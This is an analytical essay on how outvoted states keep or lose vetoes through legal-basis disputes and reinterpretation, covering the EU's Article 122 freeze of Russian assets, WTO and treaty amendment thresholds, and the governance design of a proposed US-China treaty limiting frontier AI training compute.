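### How the Court checks a legal basis

The Court of Justice held in 1987 that an institution must base its choice of legal basis on "objective factors which are amenable to judicial review", not simply on its conviction about the aim it is pursuing. In that case the Council had based tariff rules partly on an article requiring unanimity. The Court found that the trade article, which required only a qualified majority, was sufficient, and annulled the rules. The Court's test can therefore remove the veto that unanimity gives each member state, as well as restore it.

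The main factors in choosing a legal basis are the measure's aim and content. Finabel (2026), a body for cooperation between European armies, calls this the "classic aim-and-content test". If a measure has two aims, the judges look for the main one and apply the treaty article that covers it. They accept two legal bases only if the aims are inseparable and the two procedures are compatible.

Germany used this test to overturn a law on which other governments had outvoted it. In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising, including on ashtrays and parasols in cafés. The treaty did not allow the EU to harmonise national health laws, so it based the ban on the single-market article. Germany argued that banning advertisements on café parasols does nothing for trade between countries. In October 2000, before the deadline for applying the ban, the Court agreed and annulled the whole directive,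 holding that a measure under that article must genuinely aim to improve the single market. In 2003 the EU adopted a narrower ban covering media such as newspapers and radio, and in 2006 the Court rejected Germany's challenge to it.

Britain gained much less from its own victory in the hormones case. The Council had banned the hormones by qualified majority, and Britain argued that the ban also needed an article requiring unanimity. The Court rejected this argument and annulled the ban only because the Council had voted in writing despite objections from Britain and Denmark, when its rules required every member to consent to a written vote. The Council adopted the ban again within weeks.

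### Freezing Russia's money as an economic measure

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €200 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it is held by Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was a sanction, so it would lapse unless all 27 governments agreed to renew it every six months. In late 2025, with the next deadline on 31 January 2026, the Commission wanted to use the money to back a large loan to Ukraine. The loan would have been hard to arrange if one government could release the assets a few weeks later by refusing to renew the freeze.

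On 12 December 2025 the Council prohibited any transfer of the assets back to Russia, relying on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when some goods, such as energy, become very hard to obtain. It does not specify a voting rule, so the treaties' default, a qualified majority, applies, and it gives the European Parliament no role. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, counts five regulations based on the article in the twelve years to 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025.

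The Council of the EU had to explain why keeping a foreign central bank's money was economic policy. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) first cites the damage the war had already done. Annual growth in the median member state in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points below forecast, and governments had spent more than €365 billion to shield people and firms from high energy prices. The regulation then argues that Russia's budget was under such strain that any money it recovered would go into the war. On this argument, Russia could pay for more sabotage and drone incursions inside the EU, which would further disrupt the economy, and the war would last longer, so member states would have to spend more on Ukraine. The European Commission had argued in its proposal that the ban on returning the money had its own economic purpose and complemented the existing sanctions.

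The Council described the ban as temporary and reversible. It is meant to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid enough reparations to rebuild Ukraine without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the situation every year, starting by 31 December 2026. To wind the ban down, the Council must amend the regulation, which takes a Commission proposal and a qualified majority. A blocking minority can therefore keep in place a freeze that any one government could previously end by refusing to renew it. Similarly, a little over a quarter of the Whaling Commission's voting members can keep the whaling moratorium in place.

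### The vote and the objections

According to press reports, 25 governments voted in favour, while Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The Council voted in writing, which Kreilinger says requires every member's consent. If so, Hungary could have insisted on a meeting, though it would have lost the vote there too.

Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step "unlawful" and said it would irreparably damage the Union. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, warned that using the assets could harm American peace efforts.

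Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted in favour but reportedly added a statement to the minutes that the decision should not "constitute precedent" for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. If they had joined Hungary and Slovakia in voting against it, the six would have represented only about a fifth of the EU's population and could not have blocked it. In 1946 the Soviet delegate Gromyko similarly asked that his abstention in the Security Council not be treated as a precedent, but abstention soon became routine there.

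Academic critics think the Council was wrong to use Article 122. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly a foreign policy measure, so the Council exceeded its treaty powers by adopting the ban by qualified majority. A Völkerrechtsblog post raised a related doubt about using the article to support the proposed loan to Ukraine, because emergency measures should be exceptions. The EU had used Article 122 only months earlier for SAFE, a loan scheme for buying weapons.

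Other lawyers read Article 122 more broadly. Merijn Chamon, a specialist in EU law, argued in 2024 that it gives the EU a neglected power over economic policy, and he criticised the European Parliament's proposal to rewrite it. Finabel notes that the Court treats energy as only one example of what the article covers and gives the Council wide discretion in using it.

On aim and content, the critics seem to have the better argument. Two of the three conditions for ending the ban are that Russia stops fighting and pays reparations, which are normal aims of sanctions. The assets had been frozen for almost four years, and the immediate danger was that a government might veto the next renewal. The Council did not mention this danger in the regulation. The Council's economic reasoning would also cover almost any sanction against a state whose aggression costs Europe money. But the words "appropriate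 to the economic situation" are very broad, and the harm to Europe's economy was real. The Court may well hesitate to replace the Council's judgement with its own.

### Hungary's other vetoes

Hungary lost one veto on 12 December but used another a week later. EU leaders could not agree on a loan backed by the Russian assets, so on 19 December they decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine against the EU budget. That required a unanimous change to the budget rules, which Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia accepted on condition that they would not have to pay for the loan. The unanimity requirement thus let small states get an exemption they could not have got under qualified-majority voting.

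Kreilinger had warned that governments opposed to the workaround might retaliate by vetoing other decisions. It is hard to say how often this has happened, because Orbán was already blocking decisions on Ukraine. Among other things, he held up repayments to member states that had sent it weapons. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine* (2026), those repayments were still blocked in September 2026, five months after Orbán lost an election, because governments disagreed about how to divide the money.

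### The cases in Luxembourg

On 9 March 2026, Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the asset regulation. The Russian newspaper Kommersant summarised Hungary's arguments in *Необъяснимые заморозки* (2026). Hungary denies that there was a sudden crisis or a direct link between the EU's economic situation and the ban. It says the measure is a sanction and therefore needed the unanimous foreign policy procedure, and that Article 122 requires a time limit, which the regulation lacks. It also complains of legal uncertainty and inadequate reasons.

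Russia's central bank has sued as well. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) gives the case number as T-150/26. The case is before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. A lawyer told Kommersant that a ruling in Hungary's case would bind the General Court if it came first.

Hungary and Slovakia are also challenging a law that phases out Russian gas. The EU adopted it on 26 January 2026 under its ordinary powers over energy and trade, which require only a qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it and Bulgaria abstained, The Insider reported. In its application (Official Journal of the EU, *Case C-398/26*, 2026), Slovakia argues that a law restricting trade with one country because of a war must rest on the sanctions article alone, and that the EU chose other articles for "a specific purpose",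 presumably to avoid the two governments' vetoes. Hungary also claims the law has the wrong legal basis, according to MLex's *Hungary challenges EU law phasing out Russian gas imports* (2026).

The gas law fits its legal basis better than the asset freeze does. Reducing dependence on an unreliable supplier is an ordinary aim of energy policy, and the EU would have reason to pursue it even if the war ended.

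The European Parliament, as well as governments, has objected to Article 122. In August 2025 it sued the Council over the SAFE loans because the article had excluded it from the decision. A research briefing by its own staff, EPRS (2025), had noted that the article allows a quick response to crises but bypasses Parliament. Parliament supported the loans themselves, however. According to its *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, it asked the judges to keep the loans in force until the ruling.

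### Where the Court has no say

Under the foreign policy procedure, a government usually keeps its veto but cannot go to court. In May 2024 the Council agreed to spend the profits from the frozen assets on military aid for Ukraine. Hungary stood aside from the decision allocating the money through "constructive abstention", which lets a government abstain from a foreign policy decision without blocking it. The following month the committee that runs the aid fund gave the first instalment to Ukraine's armed forces without letting Hungary vote, on the ground that Hungary had abstained on the earlier decision.

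Hungary sued over its lost vote. On 9 September 2026, the General Court announced that it had no jurisdiction (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24*, 2026). The treaties generally keep judges out of foreign policy, except in cases about sanctions against particular people or firms and disputes about the border between foreign policy and other EU powers. The court found that neither exception applied. Because the committee had made a political or strategic choice, the judges could not even examine whether it had followed the voting rules. Hungary may appeal on points of law.

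So the Council's use of Article 122 took away Hungary's veto but gave it access to a court. If the Council had treated the new freeze as foreign policy, Hungary could have vetoed it but would have had little chance of getting judges to review how the Council voted.

The ruling also gives governments a reason not to abstain. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (September 2026) reported that Germany was campaigning for governments to abstain more instead of using their vetoes, and for a "more creative" interpretation of the treaties. A government that abstains on a decision may lose its vote on how the EU carries it out, with no court to hear its complaint.

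### How well the Court protects an outvoted state

An outvoted EU government has much easier access to a court than Liberia and Panama had in the maritime dispute. It can sue alone, does not have to show that the measure harms it, and gets a binding judgment. Germany's successful challenge to the tobacco advertising ban also shows that the judges will sometimes annul a law that most governments and the European Parliament supported.

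The main problem with a legal challenge is time, because a lawsuit does not suspend the measure, as Eunews (2025) noted about the SAFE loans. A government can ask for an interim order, but it must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, said the gas case could take up to two years, according to Babel's *Hungary goes to court over ban on Russian gas imports*. Hungary sued in February 2026, so a judgment might not come until early 2028. By then Hungary would have had to find other gas, because the last exemptions for long-term pipeline contracts run out in autumn 2027.

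The asset freeze is easier to undo, because Russia still owns the assets. If the Court annuls the regulation, the freeze will again depend on the ordinary sanctions, which must be renewed every six months. The Court can also keep an annulled measure in force temporarily, which would give governments time to negotiate a replacement.

A government may also abandon its lawsuit. In February, Szijjártó said that his party had to win the coming election to see the gas case through, as Magyar Nemzet's *Hungary Challenges Brussels' Regulation at the European Court of Justice* (2026) reported. The party lost in April, and Péter Magyar's government has been more cooperative with the EU. Kommersant pointed out that the new government could withdraw the case about the Russian assets. Poland had already withdrawn its challenge to an earlier energy measure based on Article 122. Governments are free to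 change their minds, but the judges may then never rule on a doubtful use of the article, and other governments can cite that use as accepted practice.

The Court is also an EU institution whose rulings help define the EU's powers, so it is not a neutral outsider. Political scientists disagree about how far it avoids rulings that governments might overrule or ignore. Based on the record here, the Court protects an outvoted state fairly well when a law has a narrow purpose and its effects can be delayed until the Court rules. The protection is much weaker in an emergency, when the judges allow more discretion and the measure takes effect at once.

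### Giving up the veto by agreement

The treaties contain a formal way to replace unanimity without a full amendment. Under a bridging clause, the heads of government can agree unanimously to let the Council decide certain non-military foreign policy questions by qualified majority. In October 2026 the Commission proposed using such clauses for sanctions, the news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported. A month earlier, Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) listed 11 governments that wanted to explore the idea, including France, Germany and Spain.

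This would be a more honest way to remove the veto than calling a sanction an economic measure, because every government would have to agree to lose it. That requirement will also make it difficult. Euractiv reports that smaller countries resent Germany's campaign because they see unanimity as a possible lifeline. If even one of them refused, the veto would stay and the majority would have a reason to turn to Article 122 again.

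## Amendment thresholds and interpreters compared across many bodies

The EU treaties can be amended only by unanimity, so a disputed use of them is as hard to correct as the treaties are to change. Drafters set high amendment thresholds to preserve the original bargain, but once someone has given the text a new meaning, any such threshold protects that meaning too.

### Eight votes out of ten

If a treaty has ten members and eight must agree to amend it, any three can block an amendment. When a court, board or secretariat adopts a new reading of an article, members who dislike it need eight votes to restore the old meaning by amendment, so the new reading survives if three members support it. In general, if *k* of *n* members must agree to amend, a reading needs *n* − *k* + 1 supporters to be safe from reversal by amendment. With ten members, that is five supporters when amendment takes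 six votes, three when it takes eight, and one when it must be unanimous.

An interpreter can make a change that members could neither adopt nor reverse by amendment. Suppose an article concerns yearly inspections, and each of the ten members wants a different number, from one to ten. Everyone has so far read the text as requiring three. Members who want more cannot amend it, because only seven members want at least four, which is too few to pass even an increase to four. The organisation's lawyers then announce that the text requires eight, which adds five inspections without a vote. Opponents cannot undo this by amendment, because only seven members want seven or fewer, which is too few to pass even a cut to seven.

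When an amendment needs eight votes, any number from three to eight is safe from amendment. If six votes were enough, only five and six would be safe, while under unanimity every number from one to ten would be safe.

The example assumes that members can reverse a reinterpretation only by amendment. In practice, they can also press the interpreter to change its reading, refuse to comply, withhold money or leave. If a simple majority of members controls interpretation, six of them can adopt a reading and a different six can later drop it, as the World Bank's directors could with lending for better government. The three supporters must also be willing to hold out in public against the other seven, who may offer them something to give way.

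### Does the EU's court listen to governments?

If the theory is right, an interpreter that wants a particular result will go as far as it can without provoking a reversal. Political scientists have tested this mainly on the EU's Court of Justice. When a national court asks the Court what EU law means, any member government can submit its view, so researchers can compare what governments wanted with what the judges decided.

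Larsson's doctoral thesis, *Minoritarian Activism* (2016), comes very close to the ten-member example. He argues that the Court needs the support of at least a minority of governments to change the EU against the wishes of the majority. On this view, the Court became powerful because governments disagreed on most important issues, and it faces a backlash when they are united.

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) started the argument with *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, which found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the Court's rulings. They attributed this to the threat that governments would override a ruling with new law and the threat that a state would disobey it. Their cases ran from 1987 to 1997, and they measured whether the Court sided with the plaintiff in the national lawsuit. Naurin, Cramér and colleagues (2013) call this a fairly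 crude measure in *Coding observations of the Member States and judgments of the Court*.

Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion, that the threat of override was not credible. Scholars on their side of the debate stress that reversing a treaty interpretation requires an amendment that every government can veto, and that even ordinary EU laws must get past many opponents. On this view, as in the ten-member example, judges have almost no reason to fear an override.

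Larsson and Daniel Naurin then examined the question with better data in a 2016 article that forms part of the thesis. Naurin's team had obtained court reports from the Swedish foreign ministry's archive because the Court had restricted access to them. The team requested 1,896 cases from 1997 to 2008 and coded 1,593 of them, which contained 3,845 legal questions. For each question, they recorded whether a government's answer, and the Court's, meant more or less European integration. Most of the missing cases had no oral hearing, so they were probably less contentious. When a second person recoded 50 cases, agreement on nearly all the measures was between 83% and 100%.

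Larsson and Naurin found that rulings tended to follow the positions governments had taken, and they explain this as judges adapting to the risk of a backlash. The correlation is good evidence that the Court and the governments often agree, but weaker evidence that judges fear a backlash, since governments may choose to make submissions when the law favours them. Governments also make submissions rarely. The most common number in a case is one, usually from the country where the case began.

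König and Eschenwecker (2025), in *The European Court of Justice and legal European integration*, give more reason for caution. They examined over 5,000 questions from 1995 to 2011 to see when the Court lays down a broad rule for later cases instead of a narrow one. Governments' views had a detectable but marginal effect. The views of the European Commission and the Advocate General, a legal officer who advises the Court before it rules, mattered more. A strong signal from these two made a broad rule at least 2.5 times more likely on average than strong signals from governments alone.

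This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a court could consider governments' positions when choosing a winner and still follow legal advice on how broad to make its rule. The Court may also agree with the Advocate General simply because both are reading the same law. König and Eschenwecker do not claim to have isolated causes. Together, the studies make it likely that governments have some influence on the Court, but their findings differ on how much, and none measures how many supporters an interpretation needs.

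### When governments did reverse the Court

*Political and constitutional overrides* (Larsson, 2021) also tests the theory, by looking for reversals. It examines the 27 rulings between 1997 and 2008 that met the most resistance. In each, governments with 30% of the votes in the Council had argued against further integration, and the Court ruled for it anyway. Later EU laws undid or changed the effect of seven of these rulings, but none reduced the Court's own powers.

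Three of the seven rulings lost their effect on the point at issue. Two had opened national student support to students from other member states, but a 2004 law let governments refuse it to those without permanent residence. The third had required Britain to pay the full cost of some hospital treatment abroad. A 2011 law capped the payment at what the treatment would have cost at home.

Some of the overridden rulings had interpreted the treaties directly, which should have made them almost impossible to reverse, but the governments overrode them with ordinary legislation without trying to amend the treaties. Such legislation generally takes a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the European Parliament, and the Court did not strike it down. The lowest threshold for undoing a reading is therefore the one to use when predicting whether it will last, and it may be well below the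 threshold in the amendment clause.

The unanimity requirement did not always protect the Court either. Governments have amended the treaties in response to its rulings at least three times, for instance by adding a protocol to shield Ireland's ban on abortion. They did so during the large treaty revisions of the 1990s, when they were already bargaining over many other subjects and could trade concessions.

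Larsson picked the 27 rulings most likely to provoke a reversal, so the seven that were reversed don't give a general rate. A low rate wouldn't show that the threat of override is empty either, because judges who could foresee every override would avoid them all. Some scholars also refuse to call these laws overrides, since they see a legislature that corrects its own rules after a judgment as doing its normal job. Larsson thinks much of the dispute with Stone Sweet and Brunell is about how to define an override.

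### What amendment clauses predict

The studies of the Court concern a single organisation. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) covers far more treaties but only formal amendments. Bélanger and Morin read 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015, found rules on amendment in 335 of them, and sorted the 491 procedures into four types. The averages below show how often states had amended treaties containing each type.

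| Type | How it works | Share of procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | All must consent, and the change binds all | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Any party can stop adoption, but a party can stay out of an adopted change | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | A majority adopts, and objectors can stay out | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
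| Hard majority | A majority adopts, and objectors must accept the change or leave | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |

Treaties with no amendment procedure had only 0.10 amendments on average.

The numbers only roughly fit the idea that a veto makes amendment rarer. States amended hard-veto treaties more often than soft-veto treaties, although a hard veto is the stricter rule. Eight states can probably agree more easily than thirteen. The high figure for soft majorities also partly reflects subject matter, since 53% of annex-only procedures are of this type, and adding a species or a chemical to a list is easier than changing who has power. The averages do not adjust for these differences or for the age of each treaty.

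Soft majorities can avoid the ten-member problem because members who want a change can make it without binding the rest. That removes one reason to force the change through by interpretation. The nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol had the same advantage. The drawback is that members have different obligations. Under the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, Australia had accepted none of 20 newly banned substances when Bélanger and Morin wrote, while India had accepted eight and China 11. Soft majorities would not work for changing a voting rule, since an organisation cannot count the same vote under two thresholds.

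Powerful states seem to recognize the value of a veto. The United States and Russia belong to treaties with hard vetoes more often than most states do, and these treaties tend to have members that are more unequal. A few clauses would let a majority impose important changes on a state without its consent, but states have never amended the treaties that contain those clauses.

The survey cannot show whether rigid treaties are reinterpreted more, because it counts only changes to the text. The members of an unamended treaty may have kept its meaning or changed it in other ways.

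### National constitutions

Scholars of national constitutions have more cases to compare. In a 2015 article, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton asked whether the constitutional amendment rule matters at all. They compared amendment rates across national constitutions and found that the formal difficulty of amending a constitution poorly predicted how often a country amended it. The rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution predicted it better. They used that earlier rate as a measure of "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about how readily a constitution should be changed.

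This is a reason not to read too much into a number like eight out of ten. Countries may amend often despite strict rules, because politicians expect to, or leave the text alone despite loose ones. But past amendments could also reflect things besides culture, such as a party system in which one side regularly wins large majorities.

The findings do not transfer easily from national constitutions to treaties. A new international organisation has no previous constitution from which to measure its amendment culture. An election can give one party enough seats to amend a national constitution, but no election replaces two-thirds of a treaty's members. Citizens and provinces usually cannot leave a country because they dislike a ruling, whereas states can leave a treaty body, as Japan left the Whaling Commission. National courts also tend to have compulsory jurisdiction and police to enforce their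 judgments. The study counted formal amendments, so like the environmental survey it cannot show how much the meaning of an unamended text had changed.

### The WTO's rule on interpretation

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is unusual because its founders tried to stop members from using interpretation to get round the amendment rules. Article IX:2 of its 1994 constituent treaty gives members "the exclusive authority to adopt interpretations" but says they shall not use it "in a manner that would undermine the amendment provisions". An interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of all members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. With the 166 members that the WTO had from August 2024, an interpretation needs 125 votes, and 42 members can block it.

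In a body of ten, a three-quarters majority would be eight votes, the same number an amendment needs. Under that rule, the lawyers who raised the number of inspections from three to eight would have failed. The WTO's three-quarters rule for interpretations is in one respect stricter than its rule for most amendments, which take effect once two-thirds of the members accept them, but an interpretation does not need domestic ratification.

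In the WTO's first thirty years, its members adopted no interpretation under this article. The European Communities asked for one in January 1999, during a dispute with the United States over bananas, and did not get it. WTO members almost always decide by consensus rather than by vote, and a government that benefits from an existing reading has no reason to help change it. For most trade rules, the council in charge of the agreement must first recommend the interpretation.

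Members could reach the same result by other means. In 2001 trade ministers agreed by consensus that states should normally wait at least six months before enforcing a new technical regulation, although the treaty text required only a "reasonable interval". The United States waited three months before enforcing a ban on clove cigarettes, and Indonesia complained. In 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, held that the ministers' decision was not an interpretation under Article IX:2, because no council had recommended it. But it treated the decision as a later agreement between the parties under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, and the United States lost on that point.

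### The Appellate Body as working interpreter

The WTO's Appellate Body came to decide what the trade rules meant in each dispute. It had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Under the dispute rules, its reports took effect unless every WTO member agreed to reject them, including the government that had just won. In 2008 it told the panels that hear cases at first instance to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Three people could therefore establish an interpretation that only a vote of 125 governments could replace under Article IX:2. That article governed the interpretations that governments adopted by vote but did not restrict those the tribunal made in deciding appeals.

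The United States objected most to the rulings on "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign firm is dumping goods, which means selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 at home and makes two sales in America, one at $90 and one at $110. On average it is not dumping. Zeroing counts the second sale as zero instead of $10 above the home price, which leaves $10 of dumping and a reason to impose a duty.

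The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing from 2001. American officials replied that the treaty did not forbid it, and that the agreement on dumping required panels to accept any permissible reading by a national authority. This was a serious argument, since the text does not mention zeroing. The United States tried to write the practice into the rules during the trade talks of the 2000s, but most other governments that took a position opposed it.

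In a 2020 report, the Office of the US Trade Representative criticized the Appellate Body's rulings on zeroing. It also complained that the tribunal missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its own decisions as binding precedent. The treaty text clearly supported the complaint about the deadline.

The United States could not win 125 votes for its reading, but it could stop the tribunal without them because the dispute rules require consensus to appoint members. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because of rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

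By 2025, 130 governments, or 78% of the membership, supported a proposal to start filling the tribunal's vacant seats. That is more than Article IX:2 requires for an interpretation. They could have tried to adopt one based on the dispute rules, which say that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", and some trade lawyers urged them to break the deadlock by voting. But the dispute rules can change only by consensus, so the United States, which had disabled the tribunal, could have argued that such an interpretation undermined the amendment provisions, invoking a clause the founders wrote to protect outvoted members.

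All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body were still empty at the start of 2026. Panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because no one can hear the appeal. Governments had made about thirty such appeals by 2025. Since 2020, the EU, China and some other members have used a substitute arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, but the United States has stayed out.

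The ban on zeroing has also become less secure. In April 2019 a panel in a dispute over Canadian lumber departed from the Appellate Body and allowed one form of zeroing. Canada appealed, but nobody has heard the appeal. An interpretation can therefore weaken without an amendment or a vote if a single state can remove the body that enforces it.

### The seven historical cases compared

The disputes at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the work of the chemical and nuclear inspectors involved several bodies, so they take up more than one row in the table.

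| Case | Safeguard | Who changed it, or tried to | Majority used | Outside review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Veto | Council members and presidents | Mostly unchallenged rulings | ICJ accepted the practice on abstention in 1971 | Only a vote against blocks a decision |
| General Assembly | Two-thirds for important questions | The Assembly | Simple majority | None of the disputed votes | Uneven, but firm for elections |
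| ICJ: UN admission | Security Council recommendation | Argentina proposed a new reading | None | ICJ, 1950 | Kept |
| ICJ: maritime committee | Seats for the largest fleets | The organisation's Assembly | Election by the Assembly | ICJ, 1960 | Restored, later amended |
| ICJ: right to strike | Only duties a state has ratified | Labour organisation's supervisory bodies | No vote of the parties | ICJ, 2026 | Objectors lost |
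| Whaling | Three-quarters for binding rules | A changed membership | 78% of votes cast | ICJ, 2014, on research permits | Threshold kept, now protects the ban |
| Chemical inspectors | Every member's veto over amendments | Conference of members | 77% of votes cast | None | New power, still disputed |
| Nuclear inspectors | Limits in each state's agreement | Board of Governors | Board decisions | None | Wider checks, with a protocol for the rest |
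| World Bank and IMF | Ban on political lending, access to loans | Executive directors | Half the votes at most | None | Both loosened, 85% rule kept |
| European Union | Unanimity for sanctions | Council of the EU | Qualified majority | Cases pending | Veto avoided for one asset freeze |

The table cannot be used to estimate how often safeguards survive, because it includes only cases that somebody disputed. It leaves out voting rules that members have always obeyed without comment, which give researchers little to study, and changes that nobody noticed. To estimate a survival rate, researchers would have to list every safeguard in a large set of treaties before knowing what became of it, then follow how members applied each one.

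## A US-China agreement to halt superintelligence

No international body has authority over frontier AI (the most capable models), and in late November 2026 governments were still discussing whether to create one. On 21 September, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The president of the European Commission also signed.

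The statement calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain levels of capability (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify those levels. The United States and China did not sign it, and neither did Britain, France, India or Japan (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)).

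Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports both his speech and a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents.

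On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted them to develop it "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the outcome as a political appeal and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also reports Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley's complaint that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. The UN's next global dialogue on AI governance is due in New York in May 2027 (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*).

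In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the most detailed draft of a treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. The treaty would leave nearly every decision to the United States and China, neither of which has committed to such an agreement. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to halt its development until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They accept that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

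### Two members, each with a veto

The draft limits the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that computers perform. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train freely below that range.

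Article III sets up an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council makes policy, approves the budget and appoints a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body. It acts by consensus, and "if consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted". Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council settles disputes under Article XI. Under Article XIV, it amends the agreement by consensus, while the technical body can change definitions.

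The two states would therefore have the authority to interpret the treaty as well as the votes. Article III makes no exception for a Council member that is a party to a dispute. If another country accused China of secret training, China could apparently block a ruling against itself. The UN Charter at least requires permanent members of the Security Council to abstain from voting on some disputes to which they are parties, although they have stopped doing so.

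The draft also explicitly allows reinterpretation. Article II defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, then adds that their scope "may be elaborated and modified through the operation of the Agreement". By joining, a state would consent to such changes in advance. It could still argue that a particular change went too far, but it would have little basis for claiming that widening the definition requires an amendment.

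A second sentence in Article II gives technical changes more force. If AI development exceeds the limits in Article IV and lacks the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence. If the technical body lowered the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the parties would have to assume that a laboratory training a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP was trying to build superintelligence, even though the same training had been lawful, with approval, a month earlier. This assumption matters because Article XII allows "Protective Actions", and the commentary mentions disabling a violator's chips.

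The draft is less clear about research. Article III lists the articles that the technical body may implement by proposing new definitions, but the list omits Article VIII, which restricts research on AI algorithms and chips. Yet the Director-General's emergency power does cover the boundaries of restricted research. A state opposed to tighter research limits could argue that the omission was deliberate and that permanent changes need an amendment. Its opponents could cite the broad wording of Article II. The omission may be an oversight, but similar oversights caused several of the disputes at the UN.

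### Raising the limit tenfold

Governments that wanted to raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP could treat this as a technical change, because under Article IV the technical body "may modify these thresholds" through the process in Article III. The Director-General would propose the new number, and either the United States or China could veto it. An amendment would need a consensus of the Council, so the same two states could also block that.

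Neither the US nor China could lose its veto through a classification decision, as Hungary did in the EU, because a two-member Council cannot form a majority without both of them.

The routes still differ, for example in how clear the effect of silence is. If the Director-General proposes 10²⁵ and China does not respond, it is unclear whether the limit has changed. The words "may modify" and "veto" suggest that it has, since nobody objected. But under Article III the technical body also "proposes" changes, which suggests that someone must approve them. The Security Council had to settle a similar question when permanent members began to abstain. An amendment raises less doubt, although states can also disagree about whether a silent member has joined a consensus.

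The Director-General also decides whether to propose a technical change. The Council could recall a Director-General over that decision, but recall would presumably need consensus, so one member could keep a sympathetic official in office until the four-year term ended.

National legislatures might also give governments a reason to avoid formal amendment. If the United States ratified the agreement as a treaty, an amendment would normally go back to the Senate, but a technical change would not. Colombia's delegate objected to informal change for this reason in 1968. A president who wanted a higher limit but lacked the Senate votes would have a good reason to call the increase technical.

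Governments could also allow larger training runs without changing the limit. Article IV lets the technical body exempt safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". An exemption can cover training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Either Council member can veto an exemption, but the last category is broad enough to cover almost anything both want.

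Even if a higher limit were approved, any training above 10²² FLOP would still need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either side can refuse, so a country that had failed to veto the new limit could still stop each large training run. Because the article names the two countries, they alone would hold this power even if the Council admitted other members.

### The thirty-day power

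Article III lets the Director-General change the training limits without first asking the Council when "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval, which either member can refuse.

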